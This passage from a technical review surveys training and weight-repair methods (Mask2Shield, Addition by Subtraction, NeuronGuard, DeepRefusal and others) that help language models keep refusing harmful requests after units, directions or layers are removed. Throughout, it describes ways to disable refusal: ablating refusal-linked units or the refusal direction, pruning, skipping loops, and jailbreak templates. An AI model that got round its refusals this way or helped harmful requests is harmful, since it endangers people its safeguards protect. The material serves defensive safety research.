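A unit held at zero contributes nothing to the prediction, so training can lower this loss only by changing the rest of the network.

For the harmless request, every unit runs. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, writes a complete answer, and the model in training (the student) has to match the teacher's probabilities at every token:

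preservation loss = average over tokens of Σ p_teacher · log(p_teacher / p_student),

where the sum covers every possible next token. If the teacher gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the student gives each 0.5, the loss at that token is about 0.19. It is zero when the two agree. Each update combines both halves of a pair:

total loss = 5 · refusal loss + 0.5 · preservation loss.

Training can change all the weights. Afterward, the model runs with every unit on and needs no extra code, so any refusals it has learned are default refusals. Most training runs took less than an hour on one GPU.

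Ying and colleagues also trained three models with parts of the method missing or altered. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered harmfully after the researchers removed refusal-linked units from it. The last column shows how many answers to 100 maths problems contained refusal phrases.

| Version | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Maths answers with refusal phrases |
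|---|---|---|---|---|
| No units off in training | 220 | 120 | 225 | 0–1 |
| Random units off | 209 | 103 | 217 | 0 |
| No preservation loss | 0 | 1 | 4 | 27–73 |
| Complete Mask2Shield | 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Switching off random units helped little more than switching off none, so the choice of units matters a lot. Models trained without the preservation loss were just as safe but began to refuse maths problems. The complete method avoided that, but maths problems seldom sound dangerous, so a model could pass this check and still refuse many of XSTest's harmless prompts.

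### Choosing the units again after training

Ying and colleagues tested each retrained model by removing a new set of units, chosen on that model with a different selection rule. Removing the same set S would be too easy a test, because the model was trained with those units switched off. Across ten models, the number of harmful answers out of 313 fell from a range of 80–279 to a range of 1–44.

They compare these results with published figures for three other methods. SN-Tune, from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, strengthens the units that already support refusal. In ordinary preference training, the optimiser determines which units change. SafeNeuron, another method from 2026, freezes the important units during preference training so that the remaining weights have to learn to refuse as well. The table covers nine of the ten models.

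| Model | Original | SN-Tune | Preference training | SafeNeuron | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 253 | 252 | 175 | 137 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 260 | 251 | 203 | 151 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 273 | 245 | 183 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 258 | 255 | 56 | 44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 265 | 208 | 131 | 114 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 236 | 166 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 261 | 214 | 142 | 54 | 1 |
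| Gemma-7B | 210 | 211 | 23 | 23 | 30 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 272 | 128 | 69 | 1 |

Strengthening the existing units barely helped, as expected if the test then removes those units. SafeNeuron helped more, but on Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B it did almost no better than ordinary preference training.

The difference between freezing a unit and switching it off probably explains much of Mask2Shield's lead over SafeNeuron. A frozen unit still takes part in the computation. If the existing units give a refusal token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that token is only 0.11, so training changes the other weights little. If switching those units off lowers the probability to 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61, and training has to raise the probability by changing the other weights.

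The tenth model, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gives reason for caution about the comparison. Ying and colleagues measured 80 harmful answers for the original and 36 after Mask2Shield, while the published figure for SafeNeuron is 270. Safety training is unlikely to have made the model more than three times worse, so the two groups probably measured it differently. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test in which three models trained with SafeNeuron gave harmful answers to 21–28% of requests after unit removal, compared with 81–89% without a defence.

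Ying and colleagues also retrained four models separately and tested them with another removal procedure. After the last round of removal, the retrained models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 6% of AdvBench requests, compared with an average of 96% for the original models. The retrained Gemma-2-9B had a puzzling result on StrongREJECT, which scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.26 before any units were removed, while the original averaged 0.006. The score hardly changed as more units were removed, and the same model gave almost no harmful answers in the other tests. The scorer may have wrongly scored some fixed feature of the model's refusals as harmful, but confirming this would require checking the answers by hand.

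### What the training cost

Mask2Shield was a worse choice than ordinary preference training for Gemma-7B. The model lost more accuracy than any other, with its GSM8K score falling by about a fifth, from 33.2% to 26.5%. Ordinary preference training left the score at 31.0% and made the model slightly safer after unit removal than Mask2Shield did.

Accuracy fell by about two percentage points for Phi-4 and the two smallest Llama models. The other five models with results in the table above gained between 0.1 and 5.8 points. Most of these scores have a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the small drops could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. Ying and colleagues suggest that a new model family may need its own balance between the two training losses.

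### When removal destroys the text

A model might give few harmful answers only because the test removed too few units. Ying and colleagues therefore removed increasing shares of the units in the retrained Llama-3.2-1B, starting with those most strongly linked to refusal. A second model judged whether each answer was valid text.

| Share of units removed | Harmful answers, refusal-linked units | Harmful answers, random units | Valid answers, refusal-linked units |
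|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 313 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 313 |
| 2% | 11 | 2 | 313 |
| 5% | 18 | 2 | 213 |
| 10% | 16 | 2 | 0 |

At 5%, about a third of the answers were not valid text. At 10%, none of them were valid, and the model repeated short meaningless patterns. The harm classifier still labelled 16 of these broken answers harmful, the same kind of error Llama Guard made on early exits from an image encoder. The last row therefore doesn't show whether the model was safe or dangerous.

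The useful evidence is in the rows above it. Even if all 18 harmful answers at 5% were coherent, they would make up only about 8% of the valid answers. Refusal in this model now seems to share enough of the network with ordinary writing that removing one damages the other. This is good for safety, though the result comes from a single small model.

### Removing the units gradually

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, also train with important units off, but they switch them off in stages. They rank the chosen units by importance to refusal, freeze them all, and switch off the top fifth. They then train the model with direct preference optimization, switching off the next fifth every 200 steps, so all the chosen units are off from step 800 onward. At the end, they switch every unit back on, so the finished model has its original refusal units as well as whatever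 the rest of the network has learned.

The preference data include 1,000 safety examples, 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless prompts from XSTest. For the harmless prompts, the preferred answer is the model's own helpful reply and the rejected answer is a stock refusal, so the loss directly penalises over-refusal.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switch the units off gradually for two reasons. Switching them all off at once removes most of the model's refusals, and rebuilding those from nothing would take more data and training. Doing so also weakens the model's other abilities, so training would start from a damaged network. They begin with the most important units because switching off minor ones leaves the model refusing as before, so it would have little to learn.

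They tested the schedule on Gemma-2-2B. The numbers below are average StrongREJECT scores after the units were removed, where 0 means a refusal or a useless answer and 1 means specific, convincing help with a harmful request. The untrained model scored 0.71.

| Units off during training | Score after unit removal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 7% |
| Random units, in stages | 0.50 | 6% |
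| All chosen units from the start | 0.38 | 3% |
| All at the start, then restored in stages | 0.31 | 3% |
| Chosen units, in stages (the full method) | 0.23 | 4% |

Gradual removal gave the best result, but the table covers only one small model. More training did not help, as four passes through the data gave 0.32, compared with 0.23 for the usual two.

Mask2Shield switches off its whole set of units from the first step and still works, so gradual removal is not always necessary. Sudden removal may work there because the harmless examples run through the intact network. In Addition by Subtraction, both harmless and harmful examples run through the damaged network, so switching off all the units at once would affect both.

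### Results on four models

The next table gives results before and after Addition by Subtraction. The first three result columns are StrongREJECT scores. For the removal procedure that was also used to choose the training units, the score is based on each request's worst answer over five rounds of removal. The prompt-attack column gives the average share of harmful requests that the model answered after ten kinds of rewording, such as slang, role play and false claims of expert approval.

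| Model | Units removed, same procedure | Units removed, another procedure | Refusal direction removed | Prompt attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
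| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

The scores in the direction column fell even though training switched off units and never removed a direction. If the models had only learned to use new units that push the running vector the same way as the old ones, removing the refusal direction would still have disabled refusal, but in three of the four models it mostly did not. Llama-3.2-3B improved least on nearly every measure, and Qwen-3-4B still scored 0.44 under the removal procedure that training had not used.

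Prompt attacks also succeeded less often, although the training data contained none. The gain varied with the kind of attack. Qwen-3-4B answered 7% of role-play requests, down from 52%, but 58% of requests that gave a false purpose, down from 93%. How much of the gain comes from switching units off is unclear. Preference training on safety examples might reduce these answers by itself, and the comparison with no units off covered only unit removal, over-refusal and two ability tests, not prompt attacks.

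The same doubt applies to truthfulness. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 percentage points in all four models. Training on preference data that rewards careful answers could produce this rise without changing where refusal is stored.

Over-refusal stayed low on 100 XSTest prompts, but the other 150 had been used in training, so rates may be higher on prompts less like those used in training. The ability tests were all multiple-choice, and most scores changed by less than four points. None of the tests required a written solution, although performance on such tasks drops first when developers remove layers.

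Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then tripled the number of removal rounds on the finished models, and the scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. By then they had removed 15% of the units, more than the share at which the retrained Llama-3.2-1B stopped writing valid text, so some of this resistance may have come from the models breaking down. They do not consider attackers who fine-tune the model.

### Whether to search again during training

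Once the chosen units are off, refusal may come to depend on another small set of units. NeuronGuard therefore chooses the units again every 200 training steps. Its safety loss has three parts: one for refusing with all units on, one for refusing with the chosen units off, and a KL term that keeps the model's predictions in the two cases close.

The rate of harmful answers after unit removal fell from 89% to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 83% to 2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 2% for Falcon3-7B. When Gao and colleagues chose the units only once for Llama, the rate was 29%, but this version also used SafeNeuron's selection rule, which may explain some of the difference. Mask2Shield and Addition by Subtraction each choose their units once, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that further rounds were unnecessary. Repeating the search seems a sensible precaution, but no one has shown that it is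 always needed.

Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that their method lowers an upper limit on attack success. Let s be the number of units that matter for refusal, ρ the share of them that training switches off, and α the chance that an attacker can exploit any one. The limit falls if the average KL divergence η between the outputs with the units on and off satisfies

η ≤ ½ · [(1 − α)^((1 − ρ)s) − (1 − α)^s]².

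With 20 units, 80% of them covered, and α = 0.05, η must be at most about 0.10. The proof's weak point is its assumption that the covered units are permanently off and out of an attacker's reach. The finished model runs with them on, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it, and the measured results are better evidence.

### DeepRefusal and the refusal direction

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), targets the refusal direction rather than selected units. This is the same kind of direction that Azizi and colleagues traced through Ouro's loops. During training, the method subtracts the part of the running vector that lies along this direction, in randomly chosen layers and at randomly chosen tokens, and the model still has to produce a refusal. With the recommended probability p of 0.5 for each choice, a given token in a given layer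 loses that part a quarter of the time.

The method also starts some answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text that the model has to stop continuing, a technique from Qi and colleagues. It therefore trains against both kinds of shallowness. Training needs only LoRA and takes about 45 minutes on one GPU.

The choice of p controls a tradeoff. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where the first two columns of results are attack success rates.

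| p | Refusal direction removed | Harmful requests hidden in code | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

Resistance to losing the direction appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5, and over-refusal rises steeply above 0.5. The results also vary by model. The trained Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers to 36.9% of requests after the direction was removed, and the trained Mistral-7B still complied with 73.5% of requests hidden in code.

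When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, attacks that removed it from the finished model succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the direction was kept fixed. They had found recomputed directions unstable. NeuronGuard's repeated search did work, so the benefit of searching again seems to depend on whether the target can be located reliably while the weights are changing.

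Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared their method, Addition by Subtraction, with DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B. DeepRefusal reduced the two scores after unit removal from 0.81 to 0.25 and from 0.84 to 0.06, although its training never switched off any units. Addition by Subtraction reduced them to 0.11 and 0.03. The methods differed more in over-refusal, with the DeepRefusal model refusing 48% of harmless XSTest prompts and the Addition by Subtraction model refusing 1%. These figures come from the competing method's developers, but Xie and colleagues, who developed DeepRefusal, also reported a high rate of 29% on a different mix of prompts.

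| Method | What training disables | When it chooses the target | How it protects harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNeuron | Nothing (it freezes chosen units) | Once | Preference training |
| Mask2Shield | Chosen units, all at once | Once | Matching a frozen teacher |
| Addition by Subtraction | Chosen units, in stages | Once | Preferring helpful answers to refusals |
| NeuronGuard | Chosen units | Every 200 steps | Training on the user's own task |
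| DeepRefusal | One direction, at random layers and tokens | Once | Training on harmless answers |

### Losing units and losing layers

All of these results come from networks that still run every layer. Ying and colleagues state that they tested only the removal of scattered units, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested units and directions. Neither group tested layer pruning or early exit, so we can only infer from how the methods work whether their models would keep refusing with layers removed or skipped.

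This training may help shortened models keep refusing, because if it spreads refusal over many layers, deleting one removes only part of it. DeepRefusal comes closest to simulating deletion during training, since it removes the refusal direction at some tokens in randomly chosen layers. But deleting a layer also removes everything else that layer computes.

None of the losses requires refusal to spread from one layer to another. Suppose refusal depends on 100 units in layer 12. Training with those units off could teach the model to refuse using another 100 in the same layer. The model would then still refuse without either group, but not if someone deleted layer 12. Deleting a layer also removes its attention part, which Mask2Shield and Addition by Subtraction leave running throughout. That matters if refusal relies on specialised attention heads, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

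Removing scattered units also does a different amount of damage from removing whole layers. Each layer of Llama-3.2-1B holds about 6% of its feed-forward units, so the two-layer cut by Dhoka and colleagues removed about 12%. The original model kept 43% of its instruction-following score after that cut, but Mask2Shield's version could not write a valid answer after losing 10% of its units, which were scattered and linked to refusal. The percentage of units removed is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work after losing layers.

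Ordinary layer pruning may also weaken refusal without removing the units behind it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues locate the safety-related units mainly in the first several layers, which pruning tools usually keep. Pruning still weakened refusal in the models that Dhoka and colleagues tested, perhaps because the layers after the gap no longer match those before it. Spare refusal units elsewhere would not necessarily correct that mismatch.

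The new training could be a disadvantage in a model that exits early. If switching off early units moves part of the refusal computation into later layers, a model that stops at layer 16 loses any part that moved past that layer. Conversely, a looped model trained to refuse at every depth might still rely on a few units that run in every loop.

These methods are more directly relevant to narrowing, as in Bielik-Minitron, because narrowing the feed-forward parts deletes units throughout the network. Deleting up to 10% of units at random from the retrained Llama-3.2-1B produced at most two harmful answers in 313. This is encouraging, although real pruning tools do not choose units at random. A developer whose model is already pruned could instead restore selected units without retraining, as *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) does for vision-language models.

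To test directly whether Mask2Shield also protects against layer removal, a researcher could take a model trained with it and a copy given ordinary safety training, delete the same layers from both, and heal both on the same harmless data. The researcher would then compare how often each model refuses harmful and harmless requests, counting only coherent answers. If Mask2Shield did not help, the researcher could train with the same refusal loss while switching off whole layers as well as units.

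## Sparing or restoring selected weights instead of retraining

Several groups preserve refusal in smaller models without retraining, either by choosing more carefully which weights to remove or by restoring a few afterwards. These methods need little computing and no external filter, so retraining is worth the extra computing only if it gives better results. But their developers tested them only on models that had lost scattered weights or channels, not on models with whole layers missing.

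### How losing weights differs from losing layers

Weight pruning sets individual numbers in a weight matrix to zero and leaves every layer in place. A common tool, Wanda, scores the weight W(i,j), which connects input j to output i, as

score = |W(i,j)| · ‖X(j)‖,

where ‖X(j)‖ is the size of input j over a set of sample texts. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 0.8 on an input of size 1 scores only 0.8, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. For each output, it deletes the lowest-scoring share of the weights. That share is called the sparsity.

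Weight pruning leaves each layer computing something close to its old correction to the running vector, while layer pruning removes that correction entirely, so the two tend to do different damage. Azizi and colleagues found that ordinary models missing whole layers lose the ability to answer before they lose refusal. Weight pruning can damage refusal first. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* reports that removing half the weights in the language model of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, lowered its average score on two picture-question tests only from 90.8 to 88.6 but raised its attack success rate from 1.9% to 14.5%. Both tests call for short answers, so they may miss some damage, but the pruned model could clearly still help with harmful requests.

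Setting scattered weights to zero speeds up a model only on hardware or software built to exploit the zeros, whereas removing layers speeds it up anywhere.

### Putting a few weights back

Hierarchical Safety Realignment repairs a pruned vision-language model in two steps. The first finds the attention heads that matter most for refusal. (Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel.) The method takes the original model, shrinks one head's matrices almost to zero, and measures how much the model's response to a harmful request changes:

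effect of a head = KL(predictions with the head on, predictions with it off).

The method scores a head over many requests by collecting the model's internal activations with the head on and off, extracting the main directions in each set, and adding up the angles between the two sets of directions. The heads with the largest totals go on to the second step.

The second step chooses single weights inside those heads, which the paper calls neurons. It computes two Wanda scores for each weight, one on harmful requests paired with refusals and one on harmless requests paired with useful answers. It then restores the weights in

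(top q% for safety ∩ top p_max% for usefulness) − top p% for usefulness,

where the last group contains the weights that pruning had kept. For one model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, the best reported settings at 50% sparsity were four heads, q = 35 and p_max = 70. A deleted weight in one of the four heads came back if it ranked in the top 35% for safety and between 50% and 70% for usefulness.

The next table gives results for six models of 7 to 11 billion parameters, all pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity. The attack success rates are averages over two sets of harmful requests.

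| Model | Before pruning | After pruning | After restoring weights | Share of lost safety regained | Weights restored per 10,000 pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.9% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 27% | 0.020 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.8% | 22.2% | 16.8% | 35% | 0.016 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.7% | 17.6% | 14.6% | 104% | 0.385 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.3% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 37% | 1.803 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.0% | 15% | 0.799 |
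| Llama3.2-Vision | 2.7% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 17% | 0.065 |

In a 7-billion-parameter model that has lost half its weights, restoring 0.016 per 10,000 brings back only about 5,600. The drop of 5.5 percentage points in Qwen2-VL is impressive for such a small change.

But most of the lost safety did not return. The repaired Qwen2.5-VL still gave harmful answers almost six times as often as the original. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral recovered fully, but pruning had reduced its safety by only three points, and with fewer than 1,000 test requests, a change of that size could be partly chance.

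The choice of pruning method mattered more than the repair. When SparseGPT, another pruning method, removed half of Qwen2.5-VL's weights, the attack success rate was 3.1% before any repair, compared with 11.0% after Wanda pruning and a repair. The model's usefulness score was about one point lower with SparseGPT.

On Qwen2-VL, the repair worked best at 50% sparsity, where it lowered attack success by 5.5 points, compared with 0.7 at 40% and 1.4 at 60%. With a regular pattern that keeps two of every four weights, which suits some hardware, the repair restored about 21% of the lost safety in both Qwen models.

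In Qwen2.5-VL, restoring whole heads instead of selected weights put back 650 times as many weights and gave a slightly worse result on one of the two tests (9.4% against 9.0%). The paper concludes that some weights in these heads reduce safety, which may be right, but the difference is two answers in 500. The experiments also didn't test for over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from refusing harmless requests.

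### Whether refusal is concentrated enough to restore

The method assumes that a few parts of the network account for much of its refusal. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence against this in LLaVA-1.6-13B. They ranked the model's components by how strongly each affected refusal, then removed half the weights from the top 30. The share of harmful requests that the model properly refused fell from 39.0% to 32.5%. Pruning 30 random components in the same way lowered it to 32.6%. Refusal in this model therefore seems to be spread over many components. This could explain why restoring weights in a few heads regained less than 40% of the lost safety in five of the six models above, although the two studies used different models and ranked components differently.

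Elluru and colleagues also counted refusals separately from incoherent answers. When they pruned half the weights throughout the model, refusals fell from 39.0% to 22.0% of answers, and another 22.0% were incoherent. Harmful answers fell from 61.0% to 56.1%, but not because the model refused more often.

A different repair leaves the deleted weights alone and strengthens the refusal direction. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that pruning rotates this direction. In one pruned version of Llama-2-7B, its cosine similarity with the original was 0.54, while storing the weights at lower precision left it at 0.99 or above. They take the direction r from the original model and edit the matrices that write to the running vector in one layer:

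new W = W + α · r rᵀ W.

This multiplies the part of the layer's output along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest gain was against adversarial suffixes, strings of odd text added to a request. Pruning had raised their success rate from 9% to 24%, and the edit cut it by 41%, to about 14%. In another version of the model, pruned by weight size alone, the edit reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 60% to about 48%, so the model remained unsafe. The edit also fills in the zeros in that layer, which loses a little of the compression. Chhabra and Khalili report no test for over-refusal after the edit, though strengthening a refusal direction can easily cause it, as Azizi and colleagues saw in looped models.

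### Deciding what to prune for each request

Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, prune while the model runs, so the missing parts change with the input. Their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, removes channels. A channel is one input to a weight matrix together with all the weights attached to it. Before deployment, they record how active each channel is on general text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts. The method then works in five stages:

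1. It picks the tokens with the largest vectors from the incoming prompts to form a small probe.
2. It runs the probe a few layers ahead to see which channels become active.
3. A gate compares this activity with the records for harmless and harmful prompts.
4. It removes the channels with the lowest scores, but if the gate has flagged the input as harmful, it first reserves places for the channels most active on harmful prompts.
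5. It runs the full input through the remaining channels.

The gate treats the activity as a probability distribution and flags the input when

KL from the harmless record − KL from the harmful record ≥ τ,

that is, when the activity is closer to the harmful record by at least a margin τ. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its own description.) With 1,000 channels and a pruning ratio of 0.3, the model keeps 700. On a flagged input, 300 of those places go to the reserved channels. Patel and colleagues reason that channels active on harmful prompts include the ones that produce refusals. They never prune the first six layers or the last three.

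At a pruning ratio of 0.3, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of prompts from WildJailbreak, compared with 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning and 32% when channels were removed at random. The relative gain in refusal rate over Probe Pruning was 50% for this model, 13% for Gemma-3-12B and apparently 37% for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama needed 10.3 billion operations per token to refuse 50% of prompts, and more under Probe Pruning. The full network needs about 13 billion, so the reduction is modest.

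Patel and colleagues report how accurately the pruned models distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, taking the full model's behaviour as correct. For Llama, this accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, so the extra refusals were probably not indiscriminate. However, the paper does not report over-refusal separately, and any over-refusal by the full model would count as correct.

This method does not make the model refuse by default, because it depends on a check at run time. It also requires keeping the complete model in memory. Someone who prunes the same weights with another tool gets no protection. The other methods in this section add patches to the released weights.

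### When pruning increases refusal

Some pruned models refuse more harmful requests than the originals. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter models, then tested them on 225 harmful tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak templates. Llama-2-Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% at 20% sparsity, but fell below its original level at 30%. Vicuna improved less, and Mistral, initially the least safe of the three, hardly changed. Pruning apparently helped only models that already had safety training.

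Hasan and colleagues suggest that light pruning stops the jailbreak text from distracting the model. In the pruned Llama, the words of the harmful task attended more to one another and less to the surrounding story, and this effect also peaked at 20% sparsity, but this is a correlation in a single model. The size of the benefit also depended on the test. With AdvBench requests in the same templates, Llama already refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning, which left almost no room for improvement, and it refused 5,706 after. Incoherent text cannot explain the higher refusal rates, because the scoring counted failed attempts at a harmful task as successful jailbreaks. Over-refusal could explain part of the increase, but the study did not measure it.

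Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, remove weights specifically to make a model safer. They first collect the model's own safe and unsafe answers and pick a varied sample of each. They then compute Wanda scores on the answer tokens alone and divide one score by the other:

importance = score on unsafe answers / score on safe answers.

A weight that scores 3 on unsafe answers and 1 on safe ones gets a value of 3. A weight that scores 10 on both gets a value of 1 and will probably stay, even though it is more active. The method then adds up the highest values within each weight matrix to find the matrix most involved in unsafe answers, deletes 10% of that matrix's weights, and repeats until about 3% of the model's weights are gone. A slower version, beam search, tries several sequences of deletions and keeps those after which the model predicts safe answers well and unsafe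 answers badly.

Beam search raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate on HarmBench from 55.7% to 93.2%. Si and colleagues also measured over-refusal, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and found that it doubled for Mistral-7B.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.1 → 7.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.8 → 7.7 |
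| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.4 → 7.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.4 → 6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, after further fine-tuning | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.6 → 7.1 |

Mistral-7B's refusal gap still widened, from 0.33 to about 0.47, so the model became more selective. The Llama model even refused fewer harmless prompts than before. All six models became less useful, by 0.4 to 1.5 points.

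The scoring probably makes the refusals look more reliable than they are. An answer counts as unsafe only if Llama Guard flags it and it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. That list includes the single words "illegal" and "unethical", so an answer that warns that something is illegal and then explains how to do it would count as safe. Azizi and colleagues found this kind of answer in a shallow looped model.

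Si and colleagues look for weights to delete that contribute more to harmful answers than to safe ones. Despite its name, their method is not a way to make a model smaller, and with 3% of its weights set to zero, Mistral-7B took 69.9 milliseconds in the speed test, compared with 70.4 before. The method is consistent with the finding that pruning weakens refusal, because ordinary pruning instead deletes the weights that contribute least to everyday text, some of which support refusal. When Si and colleagues deleted 3% in a single pass instead of step by step, unsafe answers fell only to 11.2% and usefulness dropped sharply to 2.7.

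### Costs compared with retraining

| Method | Work required | Data | Is the original model needed? | If a whole layer is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Safety Realignment | Scoring heads and weights | Usually 128 harmful and 128 harmless examples | Yes, to supply the deleted weights | Cannot repair that layer |
| Refusal-direction edit (Chhabra and Khalili) | Editing one layer | 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts | Yes, to supply the direction | Might work on a remaining layer, but untested |
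| Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning | Recording activity, then a probe at run time | General, harmless and harmful prompts | Yes, in memory whenever the model runs | Untested |
| Removing unsafe weights (Si and colleagues) | 8 to 41 minutes for Mistral-7B | The model's own safe and unsafe answers | No | Might work on the remaining layers, but untested |
| Healing with refusals (Dhoka and colleagues) | A few hundred training updates | 1 million tokens | Yes, to write the answers | Restored refusal in four models |

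The methods without training use far less data and can save memory, but they aren't always faster. Si and colleagues compare their pruning method with circuit breaking, which uses LoRA to train a model to produce meaningless text in place of harmful answers. For Mistral-7B, circuit breaking took 20 minutes and 36 GB of memory. The faster pruning search took 8 minutes and 18 GB, while beam search, the better version, took 41 minutes and the same amount of memory. For the 23-billion-parameter model, beam search took over four and a half hours, compared with 34 minutes for circuit breaking.

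Retraining a small model can also take little memory. Dhoka and colleagues did most of their healing runs for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on laptop graphics cards with 8 GB of memory. Masked training needs more memory because Ying and colleagues leave every weight trainable.

Restoring weights makes the most sense after scattered pruning, because tools such as Wanda are designed to leave a usable model without further training. If refusal is the only thing badly damaged, a repair that needs 256 examples may save the developer a training run. The case for restoring weights is weaker after layer pruning. The two layer-pruned versions of Llama-3-8B that Li and Harris tested could barely do grade-school maths, and editing a few refusal weights will not fix that. A developer has to heal such a model anyway, and adding refusals to the healing data takes very little extra work.

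## How far the gains hold across attacks, edits and model sizes

Training can restore refusal after a cut the developer chose in advance. But a user may cut the model differently, disguise a harmful request or fine-tune the weights. Larger models may also behave differently from the small ones used in most experiments. The table compares the conditions under which researchers have tested seven methods.

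| Method | Models trained | Cut trained for | Cuts tested | Attacks tested | Over-refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healing with refusals (Dhoka and colleagues) | Four, 1.2B–1.7B | One set of removed layers per model | The same cut | Plain requests only | 100 prompts |
| L-PPO (Bachu and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5, with a 7B language model | One image-encoder exit per run | That exit | Plain requests only | 150 prompts |
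| Random-depth training (Azizi and colleagues) | Ouro-1.4B and Huginn (3.5B) | Randomly drawn loop counts | Four loop counts in Ouro, six in Huginn | Two jailbreak templates, on Ouro | 200 prompts |
| SafeBridge (Wang and colleagues) | Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B | Loops 2 to 4 | One to four loops | Jailbreak prompts | Yes |
| SafeDepth (Li and Harris) | Llama-3-8B, with frozen weights | Layers that its own router skips | The same router | Three sets with jailbreak prompts | Two sets |
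| Mask2Shield (Ying and colleagues) | Ten in the main test, 1B–14B | Refusal-linked units switched off | Units chosen again by other procedures | Removal of units | Only refusal phrases in maths answers |
| Addition by Subtraction (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko) | Four, 2B–8B | Refusal-linked units switched off in stages | Units chosen by two procedures, and the refusal direction | Removal of parts, and ten kinds of rewording | 100 prompts |

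Every result in the table comes from the group that developed the method. At least three of the papers date from October 2026 or later, so outside groups have had little time to check them.

Researchers tested retrained models with refusal-linked units removed, and separately with fewer layers or loops running, but they did not test both changes together, which a person who downloads a model can make.

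### Disguised requests, removed units and further fine-tuning

Models that perform similarly on plain harmful requests can differ greatly on disguised ones. Li and Harris tested two ordinary chat models with all their layers. On HarmBench, where most requests are plain, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 4.4%. On WildJailbreak, where many requests are disguised, the rates were 8.3% and 52.1%. The healing and L-PPO experiments used only plain requests, so they could not have revealed a weakness like Qwen's.

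Shortening a model and disguising the request do more damage together than either does alone. Azizi and colleagues tried three jailbreak templates on the released Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, before any retraining. At full depth, the most effective template raised harmful compliance from 8.0% to 71.7%. Running a single loop with no template raised it to 44.7%, and doing both raised it to 83.0%. (The rates without a template were higher in this run than in the main test.) If the template and the missing loops each defeated refusal independently, the combined rate would be

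1 − (1 − 0.717) · (1 − 0.447) = 0.84,

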